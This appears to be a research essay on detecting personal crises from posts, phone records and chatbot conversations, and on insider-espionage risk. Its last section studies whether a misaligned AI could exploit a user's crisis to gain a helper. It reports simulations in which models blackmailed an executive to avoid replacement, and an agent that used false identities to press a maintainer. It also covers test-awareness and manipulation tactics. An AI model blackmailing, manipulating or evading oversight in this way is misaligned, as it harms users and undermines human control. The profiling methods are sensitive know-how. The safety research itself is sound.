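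A recruiter can also end up with mostly troubled recruits without seeking them out. Suppose he writes to 20,000 people chosen only for their access, and 20% of them are in serious difficulty. If 5% of the people in difficulty reply, but only 1% of the others, he hears from 200 troubled people and 160 untroubled ones, so about 56% of the replies come from people in difficulty. These rates are invented, but a similar difference in reply rates could explain why Yeo's three recruits were troubled, so their troubles do not prove that he sought out troubled people at the start.

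The public record better fits recruiters choosing people mainly for what they know, then learning about their troubles in conversation or benefiting from them without asking, than recruiters searching for people in crisis. A stronger test would compare people with similar access to see whether recruiters approached those in difficulty more often. If investigators still have the résumés Yeo received and his messages, they could check whether the applicants he pursued showed more visible signs of trouble than the ones he ignored.

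## Can a personal crisis be detected from language and digital traces?

Dickson Yeo learned about his recruits' troubles by talking to them. Software could in principle detect similar troubles from public posts, work emails or phone records. Researchers have tried to detect breakups, depression and job loss this way, mostly to help patients or improve economic statistics, but they studied ordinary people rather than spies.

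The older methods mostly count things. *Longitudinal Changes in Psychological States in Online Health Community Members* describes a widely used program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which compares each word in a text with lists for categories such as sadness or anger, then gives each category's share of all the words. In "I think I should call my sister tonight", first-person words make up three of the eight words, or 38%. That share is the same whether the sister has had a baby or lost her husband. Studies of phone records count calls, contacts and places visited, and look for a break in someone's routine.

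### Breakups

Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021), in *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*, studied 6,803 people who had posted about the end of a relationship on the Reddit forum r/BreakUps. The researchers collected more than a million of these people's posts from anywhere on Reddit, written from up to a year before the breakup to a year after it.

People's language began to change as early as three months before the breakup. They used "I" more and wrote less analytically, with fewer concepts and therefore fewer articles such as "the" and "a". These changes appeared even in posts about sports or cooking. Most people's language returned to normal about six months after the breakup.

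Three months' warning would be useful, but a shift that is clear across a million posts may be too small to notice in one person's. Everyone in the sample had also gone through a breakup and chosen to write about it. Someone trying to predict breakups would also find many people who had started saying "I" more often for other reasons.

People also refer to themselves more for many other reasons, including depression and anxiety, as Seraj and colleagues note. UT Austin's *Use of Pronouns May Show Signs of an Impending Breakup* (2021) reports that the researchers found similar patterns in people going through divorce and other upheavals, though the changes were weaker when the upheaval did not involve a relationship. Pronoun use therefore seems to indicate that something is wrong, but not what.

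### Depression

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, tested whether Facebook posts could identify individual patients with depression. They asked people at an emergency department to share their posts and medical records. Of the 683 patients in the study, 114 had a diagnosis of depression. For each of them, the researchers picked about five patients without a depression diagnosis, and used only what everyone had posted before the depressed patient's first recorded diagnosis.

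The Facebook model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.69 using all the earlier posts, about as accurate as the questionnaires that doctors use for screening. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without the diagnosis. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Posts used | AUC |
|---|---|
| All posts before the diagnosis | 0.69 |
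| Last 6 months before the diagnosis | 0.72 |
| From 9 to 3 months before the diagnosis | 0.62 |

The markers included sadness, loneliness, hostility and, again, words such as "I" and "my". The time of day people posted was almost useless as a predictor, with an AUC of 0.54.

Doctors often diagnose depression late, so many of these patients may already have been ill when they wrote the posts. The model may have detected an existing depression before a doctor did, which is easier than predicting a new one. *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* (Biester, Pennebaker and Mihalcea, 2022) reports that, among more than 5,000 Reddit users, words for anxiety and sadness became more common in posts before the users announced a diagnosis of depression, then declined afterwards. These users, too, may already have been depressed when their language changed.

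More severe illness may leave traces earlier. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* reports that Facebook activity could identify people with schizophrenia spectrum or mood disorders more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalization.

### How an AUC turns into false alarms

Among the people a test flags, the share who are depressed depends heavily on the base rate of depression, so an AUC of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of them are depressed.

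If the scores of depressed people and of everyone else follow bell curves with the same spread, a test with an AUC of 0.72 and a cutoff set to catch 70% of the depressed will also flag 38% of everyone else. The table shows the results for the emergency patients and for an invented workforce of 10,000, of whom 100 will receive a first diagnosis in the next six months. The last column shows results for a hypothetical test that is much better.

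| | Emergency patients, AUC 0.72 | Workforce, AUC 0.72 | Workforce, AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people | 114 of 683 | 100 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Depressed people found | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| False alarms | about 220 | about 3,800 | about 350 |
| Depressed people among those flagged | 1 in 4 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 6 |

A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more people. In the workforce, a cutoff that found only 20 of the 100 would still flag about 470 others at an AUC of 0.72.

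Seraj and colleagues suggest that a journaling app could alert users whose writing shows extreme distress and point them to help. That use can tolerate many false alarms, but a security office could not realistically question 3,800 people for sounding unhappy. Volunteers are also far rarer than depressed employees.

### Job loss

Losing a job changes where someone spends the day, so phone records can reveal it without the content of calls or messages. Toole, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Tracking Employment Shocks Using Mobile Phone Data*, studied the closure of a European car-parts plant in December 2006. About 1,100 people lost their jobs in a town of 15,000. The researchers had records from a phone company with roughly 15% of the national market.

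For each customer, they compared the share of days with a call from near the plant before and after the closure, and used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the person had worked there:

P(lost job | drop) = γ × P(drop | lost job) ÷ [γ × P(drop | lost job) + (1 − γ) × P(drop | no change)]

Here γ is the probability, before looking at a customer's calls, that the customer had lost a job at the plant. They estimated γ at 5.8%, and expected the share of days with a call to fall by 29 percentage points for someone who had lost a job there.

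If a customer goes from calling on 40% of days to calling on 5%, the formula gives a probability above 99%, because chance alone would almost never produce such a large drop. For a customer who goes from 40% to 25%, the probability rises only slightly, from 5.8% to about 7%, because a drop of that size is almost as likely for someone whose routine has not changed.

The method gave 143 customers at least a 50% probability of having lost their jobs. That is 13% of the plant's workforce, close to the phone company's market share. After the closure, total calls by people who had probably lost their jobs fell by 51% compared with other townspeople, and by 41% compared with a random sample from the rest of the country. They also used 17% to 20% fewer phone towers, a sign that they were going to fewer places.

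Toole and colleagues had no list of dismissed workers to check these results against, but they had a good indirect check. The same customers had also stopped calling from near the plant during a two-week staff holiday about four months before the closure, and the model had not used the data from that holiday.

The method is limited as a warning of a crisis because the signal appears only after people have lost their jobs, and because the researchers knew which plant to look at. An employer already knows whom it has dismissed, so the records would be more useful to an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service that had stolen them.

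### Debt

Financial distress had a weaker signal in text than depression in one small comparison. *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?* (Shaw, Payri and colleagues, 2013) presents a scale for negative feeling and another for insider risk. Coders scored ten online forum posts about each of several troubles. Posts about financial stress averaged 39 for negative feeling, compared with 98 for posts about depression and about 1 for ordinary office emails.

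A clinician picked these posts because they were about financial stress, so the comparison shows that people sound unhappy when they write about money trouble. It does not test whether software could find a debtor who never mentions money, or how early it could do so. Each group had only ten posts and the scores varied widely, so even the difference between the debt and depression groups is uncertain.

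Financial records, which continuous vetting already covers, are a more obvious place to look, because they can show an unpaid debt even if the debtor never writes about it.

### What large language models add

A large language model can use facts that a writer never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection on the way to work. Counting emotion words would reveal little about the writer, but OpenAI's GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

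The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and, where they could, worked out eight facts about each writer, such as age, occupation and income. GPT-4 matched their answers 85.5% of the time overall, with 91.5% for relationship status, 71.6% for occupation and 62.5% for income. The models were about 240 times faster than people, at a hundredth of the cost.

These percentages cover only profiles for which the researchers were fairly certain of the answer, which was 165 of the 520 people for relationship status and only 40 for income. GPT-4 therefore matched their answer on relationship status for about 29% of all the profiles, and on income for about 5%. The researchers had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts. But they had only about 11 comments per person, and a full posting history would contain more clues.

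The researchers checked GPT-4's answers against their own judgments, so if a writer lied about being married, GPT-4 and the researchers could agree and both be wrong.

Staab and colleagues used commercial software to remove places, names, dates and words such as "husband" from people's writing. GPT-4 could still infer the writer's location from slang and other context, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 55%.

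Relationship status and income also may not reveal a crisis. Someone whose marriage is collapsing is still married, and a high earner can be deep in debt. A model would have to detect a change, perhaps from posts about "our kitchen" in March and a search for a one-bedroom apartment in June. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023 and can probably do this when the posts and searches contain enough evidence, but the Reddit test did not measure this ability.

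A personal crisis may often leave no clues in a person's language or digital traces. *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect* surveyed users of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Of the 77 people who reported a stressful life event, only about 10% had mentioned it in a post. A language model may find indirect signs of some of the unmentioned events, but it cannot infer much from what people don't post.

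Estimates of personality and mood from ordinary posts are also fairly rough. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, published in 2025, collects earlier results from Facebook. In one study, what people wrote correlated with how depressed they were at 0.39, so the posts accounted for about 15% of the differences in depression between people (0.39²). For personality traits, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.63. The article contrasts such posts with answers to direct questions, which have shown promise as a more valid measure.

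A chatbot can ask those questions. In another experiment, Staab and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chatbot a hidden instruction to work out where its conversation partner lived and the partner's age and sex. The partners were also copies of GPT-4, playing invented people and told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot was right 59% of the time. Real people might be less careful than the simulated ones, or they might find the questions odd and stop answering.

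Research has since moved on to AI agents, the subject of *Profiling for Pennies* (2026). An agent that can search the web could read someone's posts and also look for a bankruptcy filing, a changed job title and a new address. These searches matter most for debt and job loss, which leave dated records. Depression and a failing marriage are more likely to show in someone's language first, but many other kinds of distress can produce the same language. *Head versus heart* found, for instance, that depression and loneliness had highly overlapping language profiles in 3.4 million Facebook posts.

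### Reading employees' messages

Employers can read messages that outsiders cannot. Shaw and colleagues tested their two scales, one for negative feeling and one for insider risk, on 994 random emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal email became public after it collapsed. The first scale covers insults and threats, as well as phrases such as "she left me" that contain no negative word. The second covers much of the critical-path model.

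Of the 994 emails, 222 contained some negative feeling. Only 36 contained any sign of insider risk, all of them among the 222, and only two scored high for it. Looking for negative feeling could therefore narrow the search, but the scale found no sign of risk in about five out of six negative emails. A sign of risk in an email also does not show that its writer went on to do anything wrong.

People did the scoring in that study. MITRE's *Sentiment Analysis Research* describes a test of whether software could replace them. MITRE specialists coded 22,644 email threads from 1,086 people by hand, then compared their coding with the results of five text-analysis tools. None of the tools was accurate enough for an insider threat program, because they could not reliably identify the specific kinds of negative feeling that matter.

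Large language models handle sarcasm and context far better than those tools, so they could plausibly do this job now. But much of the recent research tests them on computer logs from invented companies. *Insight-LLM* (2025) uses two standard datasets known as CERT. The smaller one covers 1,000 simulated employees and about 33 million actions, such as logging on or visiting a website. Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal actions by hand for 70 of the employees, which makes 7% of the staff insider threats, a far higher share than any real agency could expect to be spies.

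Detectors may do well on such data because they learn the habits of the people who wrote it. *Chimera* (2025) offers some evidence of this. It used AI agents to play the employees of simulated organizations and logged what they did. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on these logs, compared with 0.99 on CERT, where F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The new logs were also simulated, so detectors could do even worse in a real office.

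Other researchers have made their own test data. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models to write system log messages, 1% of which showed signs of an insider threat, and then had language models look for these signs. Language models may detect threats written by another model more easily than threats from real employees. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) uses a simulation with fixed rules to determine what happened, to try to avoid invented or inconsistent details. It contains 2,904 records, 96.4% of which are irrelevant to any threat.

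Simulated data protect employees' privacy and let researchers know who the culprits are. But a test that consists mainly of logons and late-night emails cannot show whether a model would recognize a divorce in an employee's messages, let alone whether the divorce mattered.

### Does distress indicate a willingness to betray?

Shaw and colleagues also scored messages from ten people who later carried out insider attacks. Other groups scored higher than these ten on the scale meant to measure insider risk.

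| Writers | Average insider-risk score |
|---|---|
| 13 disgruntled Enron employees with no known insider act | 26.8 |
| 10 posts about depression | 25.7 |
| 10 people who later attacked | 17.9 |
| 10 posts about financial stress | 7.4 |
| 994 random Enron emails | 0.07 |

The scale clearly separates all the troubled writers from random office email, but it does not distinguish the attackers from people who were merely unhappy, partly because it is designed to count mental health problems and stressors toward insider risk. The groups are also tiny and their scores vary a lot, so a larger study could change their order. The researchers checked the Enron employees only by searching for their names on Google, which would not reveal someone who had quietly stolen files.

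Scores for single texts have the same problem. Greg Smith, a director who resigned from Goldman Sachs and criticized the bank's ethics in a newspaper article, scored 46 for that article. Chelsea Manning's messages to a hacker about leaking classified documents scored 34. A long article has room for more signs than a short message, but an employer that relied on these scores would still have worried more about Smith than Manning.

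People who complain loudly ("howlers") may even be less dangerous than those who plan quietly ("hunters"), according to work by Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston that Shaw and colleagues cite. If this is true of volunteers, software that looks for distress would tend to find the wrong people.

Even a perfect detector of breakups would have limited value to a security office. It would flag every loyal employee whose relationship had just ended, and it would have missed the roughly 90% of offenders in Herbig's study who had no recent separation or divorce on record.

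Changes in one person's messages may be more informative. Shaw and colleagues analyzed 17 emails from a man who was stalking a former lover. His early emails were distraught but not threatening, so they scored higher for negative feeling than for risk. Both scores then rose and peaked just before he attacked her car. This is only one case, and the researchers knew how it ended, but it suggests that threats and plans deserve more attention than sadness.

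The insider-risk scale has items for planning, rehearsal and the feeling of having no other way out. These fit a volunteer much better than a general measure of unhappiness does. But a careful insider need not write any of this down, and the clearest written sign of willingness is a message offering secrets to an outsider, which exists only once the person has volunteered.

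## What do people tell AI chatbots about their troubles?

People who don't discuss a debt or a divorce publicly may still ask a chatbot for advice about it. AI companies and outside researchers have counted such conversations in several ways. Personal troubles make up a small share of what people type, but so many people use chatbots that even a tiny percentage of users can mean a million people.

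### How common personal conversations are

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study covered 1.5 million conversations, and software sorted them so that no researcher read users' messages. About 49% of messages were "asking", 40% "doing", such as drafting a text, and 11% "expressing".

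The 11% figure for expressing is a poor measure of how often people confide in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action, so someone who writes that his wife has left and asks how to pay the rent counts as asking. The topic of a message is a better guide. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that the study put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, or roughly 48 million a day.

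Newer data suggest that personal use has kept growing. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, found that expressing had grown to about a fifth of conversations in each of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Individual users also did more of it over time, so new users with different habits cannot fully explain the growth.

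Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published two counts of its own. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used software to search about 4.5 million conversations and found that in 2.9% of them people had an emotional or psychological need, such as advice about a relationship, counseling or company. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with one million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The two studies used different definitions, so the figures don't show that such use doubled in a year.

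| What was counted | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection, 2025 | 1.9% | about 48 million a day |
| Claude conversations with an emotional purpose, 2025 | 2.9% | 131,484 in the sample |
| Claude users asking for personal guidance, 2026 | 6% | about 38,000 in the sample |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 2025 | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |
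| Weekly ChatGPT users with signs of unusual emotional reliance on it, 2025 | 0.15% | about 1.2 million |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 2025 | 0.07% | about 560,000 |

Many users can seek personal guidance at least once even if few conversations involve it. If users seek guidance in 6% of conversations, and each of a user's conversations has the same chance of being one of them, someone who has 20 conversations has a 71% chance of seeking guidance at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰). The true share would be lower, because some people ask for guidance constantly and others never do. Still, this helps explain why surveys of whether people have ever raised a topic produce much higher figures than counts of conversations.

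*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early study of what people disclose to OpenAI's models, also gave a higher figure. It examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection from people who received free access to the models in return for sharing their chats. More than 70% contained a detected personal identifier, usually the name of a person or organization. The figure was higher partly because many users were writing stories, and the software could not tell a fictional character from a real person.

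Almost 15% of the WildChat conversations mentioned a sensitive topic that such software is not built to find, such as drug use. One user, for example, was lonely during their parents' divorce. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide, so the 15% may be too high for chatbots in general.

Complete histories avoid that problem. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected everything that paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had typed into ChatGPT. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user first gave some within the first 14% of their history. However, the screening covered facts such as age, religion and family role, which people can mention without being in any trouble.

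### Money and debt

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 35.3% of survey respondents had used ChatGPT for personal finances. In a sample of people who asked Claude for guidance in 2026, 11% (about 4,100 people) asked mainly about finance. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that finance was the second most common topic, at 15.7%, when people treated ChatGPT as an adviser.

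These figures include people with money to invest, and none shows the share who were in debt. Anthropic mentions credit card debt among the high-stakes subjects it found, and says that some people used Claude because they could not afford or find a professional. Such people are more likely than investors to be under the kind of financial pressure that the critical-path model counts as a stressor.

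Chatbot conversations may still reveal less about money trouble than web searches do. Zaman and Garimella also obtained the Google and YouTube histories of 212 of their Indian volunteers. A language model estimated income better from the searches, and age, education and voting preference better from the ChatGPT histories. The comparison covered income rather than debt, but it suggests that people who are thinking about money may leave clearer traces in short practical searches than in long conversations.

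### Relationships and divorce

Relationships were the main topic for 12% of the people who asked Claude for guidance, or about 4,500 in the sample. The category runs from crushes to marriages, and Anthropic does not say how many of these people were divorcing. Because each conversation went into only one category, a divorce discussed mainly as a money problem would have counted as finance.

Conversations about personal troubles tend to be detailed. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about relationships and personal reflection ran longer than those about translation or making images. A longer conversation gives the user time to mention details such as a lawyer's bill, their children or a friend's spare room.

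These conversations give only the user's side. Anthropic found that Claude agreed too readily with the user in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Sometimes it agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. A record of such a conversation could show quite reliably that a marriage was in trouble, but it would be poor evidence of the cause.

### Grievances at work

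About 9,800 of the guidance conversations with Claude in the sample, or 26%, were about careers, more than relationships and finance combined. Most people who ask about a career may just want a better job, so this percentage is a poor measure of resentment. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, job searches accounted for 6.9% of the conversations in which people used ChatGPT as an assistant.

The content of the conversations gives better evidence of grievances, though without percentages. Anthropic found people working through stress at work in counseling conversations, and through conflicts at work in very long ones (50 or more user messages). Mireshghallah and colleagues found that people who wanted help with a reply often pasted in private emails and texts word for word, especially about work and finances. An employee who pastes in a manager's message gives the chatbot the manager's words as well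 as his own complaint.

This is the most serious gap in the data for a model of volunteers, because Shaw gives disgruntlement a prominent place on the path. A company could count conversations in which users blame an employer over several weeks, but the published categories group those users with people editing a résumé.

### Mental distress

The figures for severe distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so adding the three groups would count them more than once. Each figure also covers only a single week, and different people are in crisis in different weeks, so the total over a year must be higher.

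OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method could change the estimates substantially. It also has to accept some false positives from its software, as would anyone searching for spies, although suicidal planning is far more common than espionage.

Milder distress is much more common. In the 2025 survey, 26.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT for mental health support. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that mental health was the topic of 24.3% of conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion. But Anthropic's counseling category also included therapists drafting clinical notes, so software that relied only on vocabulary could mistake a professional for a patient.

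### Do people tell a machine more than they would tell a person?

Experiments mostly suggest that people reveal about as much to a chatbot as to another person. Mireshghallah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Emmelyn Croes and others, which found that conversations with a chatbot can contain as much self-disclosure as conversations between people. This is probably because a chatbot seems anonymous and unlikely to judge.

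People also seem to choose similar subjects with humans and machines. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) describes experiments in which people spoke to a human, a humanoid robot or a voice-only agent. The researchers found no significant difference in the topics people chose. In other studies, people disclosed more to an artificial agent that seemed empathetic than to one that stuck to facts.

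An experiment of this kind doesn't show whom people in trouble would choose to tell, because it assigns them a listener. An officer who would tell a friend as much as a chatbot in a laboratory might tell only the chatbot at home, because the friend could report him. In Anthropic's 2026 sample, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it, so nobody can tell from the transcripts how many had confided only in Claude.

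People's conversations with chatbots also become more personal over repeated sessions, according to a 2022 study by Marita Skjuve and others cited in *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026). This matters because people use chatbots more as they get used to them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

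### How a chatbot differs from an employer

An employer usually learns of a crisis from its effects, such as a missed deadline or an unpaid bill in a credit report. A person may describe the crisis to a chatbot while still deciding what to do. The questions that Anthropic counted as personal guidance typically begin "Should I…?" If Terence Thompson is right that most volunteers consider espionage and resist it for a time, then during the weeks of hesitation an insider would be asking whether to resign, borrow or leave his wife, and he could ask without mentioning secrets.

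ChatGPT can also save details from one conversation for use in later ones, through a memory feature described in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). According to OpenAI documents quoted in the paper, ChatGPT may save something useful without being asked, and users can review and delete what it has saved. OpenAI instructs ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as facts about health, unless the user requests it.

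Dash and colleagues checked this against 2,050 memories from regular users who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed a request containing a word such as "remember" or "save", so ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without being asked, though some users may have asked in other words. Another model, GPT-4o, classified 52% of the memories as containing something psychological, such as a desire, belief or emotion. Despite OpenAI's rules, 35% of the participants had health information in memory.

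Dash and colleagues describe chatbot memories such as a note that a user fears failure, particularly over major career decisions. Charney tried to learn something similar about three spies through long conversations in prison. Credit checks and personnel files would not normally contain such a note, though it does not make the user a likely spy. Designers have begun to consider which memories a chatbot should not keep. *What should AI forget?* (2026) lists categories of sensitive messages, including debt, poor performance at work, conflict with colleagues, and a partner's infidelity, nearly all of which are stressors in the critical-path model.

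Even without saved memory, earlier parts of a conversation affect later ones. Kwok and colleagues used simulated users who revealed different amounts about themselves and then sent messages of equal intimacy. The models' replies to those messages differed depending on what had come before, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view.

A chatbot with access to a user's linked accounts could learn about troubles the user chose not to mention. ChatGPT and Claude can read a user's email if the user connects the account, and an inbox may contain a foreclosure notice or a letter from a spouse's lawyer. A linked bank account would show missed payments and sudden deposits.

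A chatbot can also infer facts that the user doesn't state. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) could recover 33% to 41% of a user's 21-fact profile from one conversation. However, a model played the user, and it was instructed to keep personal details private.

However, an employer can check an employee's account of his troubles much more easily than a chatbot can. Colleagues can contradict his version of a quarrel, and his personnel file records a suspension whether or not he admits to it. A chatbot without linked accounts has only the user's word, and the user may be lying, asking on a friend's behalf or writing a novel.

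### Officials and people with clearances

None of these results separates officials or people with clearances from other users. OpenAI's current data run to September 2026 and cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which users generally manage themselves. Anthropic's 2025 sample came from Free and Pro accounts. An intelligence analyst who uses a personal account at home could be in either sample without being identified as an analyst.

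These samples don't include conversations on governments' own chatbots, such as NIPRGPT, an experimental system that the US Air Force introduced on an unclassified military network in 2024. Employees probably confide less in a chatbot their employer can monitor, so an agency could read every message and still learn little about their marriages.

Cleared staff might tell a personal chatbot less or more than other people do. Their training should make them careful about what they type into a commercial service. But someone who fears for his clearance, as Ronald Pelton did, has a reason to ask a chatbot instead of the agency's counselor. Worry about privacy also does not always keep people quiet. Respondents to the 2025 survey had clear reservations about chatbots and privacy, but many still discussed their health and finances with ChatGPT. An anonymous survey of cleared employees could show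 which tendency is stronger.

Even if a company could recognize these employees, a sign of distress would reveal little about their loyalty. As a rough calculation, suppose the 1.2 million people with top secret clearances in the earlier example all used ChatGPT every week and resembled its other users. About 1,800 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Even if all 20 future spies were among them, only about one in 90 of the people who needed help would be a future spy.

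### What a chatbot could notice

The table below rates what a chatbot could learn about the main stressors and concerning behaviors in the critical-path model. The ratings are the author's judgments and assume a user who regularly asks the chatbot for personal advice, has its memory switched on, and has not linked an email or bank account.

"Usually stated" means the person would probably mention the matter when asking for help. "Inferable" means the chatbot could often guess it from other remarks. "Invisible" means the person would have little reason to mention it and good reason not to.

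People usually tell chatbots about most of the stressors, but chatbots can't see the breaches that bear most directly on espionage. A chatbot would therefore be well placed to learn that someone was in a crisis, but not that he was about to volunteer secrets.

| Stressor or behavior | Author's assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Stressors** | | |
| Separation, divorce or a failing marriage | Usually stated | People ask what to do, though they give only their own side |
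| Illness or a death in the family | Usually stated | Advice makes little sense without it |
| Missed promotion, demotion or dismissal | Usually stated | It comes up in requests for help with a complaint or a résumé |
| Wedding, birth or new job | Usually stated | People have little reason to hide good news |
| Debt or bankruptcy | Inferable | People may ask about loans or budgets without giving the total they owe |
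| Conflict between an employer's policy and personal beliefs | Inferable | Political questions may suggest it, but many loyal employees ask them too |
| **Concerning behaviors** | | |
| Quarrels with managers or colleagues | Usually stated | People ask for help with replies and paste in the messages |
| Heavy drinking or another addiction | Inferable | People may describe poor sleep or arguments at home and play down the cause |
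| Lateness, absence or other breaches of personnel rules | Inferable | A request for help answering a warning would suggest them |
| Unexplained spending | Inferable | Questions about purchases may not fit the person's salary |
| Unreported foreign travel | Inferable | Planning a trip reveals the destination but not whether the employer knows |
| Misuse of the employer's computers | Invisible | It leaves traces in the employer's logs, not in a private chat |
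| Mishandling of classified material | Invisible | Mentioning it would create evidence of a crime |
| Secret contact with a foreign government | Invisible | The person gains nothing by mentioning it unless he wants help with the approach |

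## Could a misaligned AI exploit a user's crisis to gain a helper?

A chatbot may learn that a user's marriage is failing before his employer does, but a misaligned AI would need more than this knowledge to gain a helper. It would have to seek human help, notice the crisis, know that the user has useful access, offer him something he values, keep his trust for as long as the help takes, and avoid detection. Here "seek" means behaving in ways that consistently work toward getting help, and does not imply human feelings or wishes.

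Nobody has publicly documented a case that meets all six conditions, and most of the evidence comes from simulations that test one or two of them. The first condition matters most because it concerns the AI rather than any one user. An AI that never seeks help recruits no one, however many users it has. If it does seek help, even a very rare response could produce some helpers. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an AI has 800 million users, as ChatGPT did in 2025, and one in 10,000 has access it could use. If 5% of those people are in a serious crisis, and 1% of the people in crisis would help, the AI has 40 potential helpers.

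### Would an AI look for a human helper?

People control an AI's permissions, the systems that monitor it and the decision to replace it. A misaligned AI could probably pursue almost any aim more freely if someone with authority removed those limits. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes three ways it might win over an employee of the company that built it. It could promise him a reward, threaten to reveal a secret, or convince him that it deserves moral concern and should be free.

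This argument about incentives does not show how often real systems would act on them. Anthropic tested one possibility, blackmail, in a simulation it published in 2025. A model with access to a company's email learned that it was about to be replaced and that the man responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

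The models used a private trouble as leverage although nobody had told them to. But the researchers had written a story in which using the affair was an obvious way to avoid replacement, so the percentages don't indicate how often a model would do this in a real office. A man who gives in to blackmail is also very different from a volunteer, because he has every reason to want the AI shut down and may report it.

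According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on this test, meaning that it never resorts to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the earlier models' blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. So when a model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

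Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests. Training it on examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. This set was quite unlike the tests, so the improvement is less likely to come from memorized answers.

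Models may still score well partly because they recognize that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this recognition raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is far below 96%, but it means a perfect score does not guarantee the same conduct elsewhere.

An incident in July 2026 provided evidence from outside a simulation. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had access to the open internet. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities to press a maintainer of a public software project to approve harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

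Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its assigned task, and there is no sign that it wanted freedom or had any other lasting aim. The institute had also switched off some safety filters and cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real. Still, an AI did try to get help from a person who had authority it lacked. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive in a later simulated test, but they expect leading models to attempt manipulation extremely rarely by default.

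### An assistant that coached an employee

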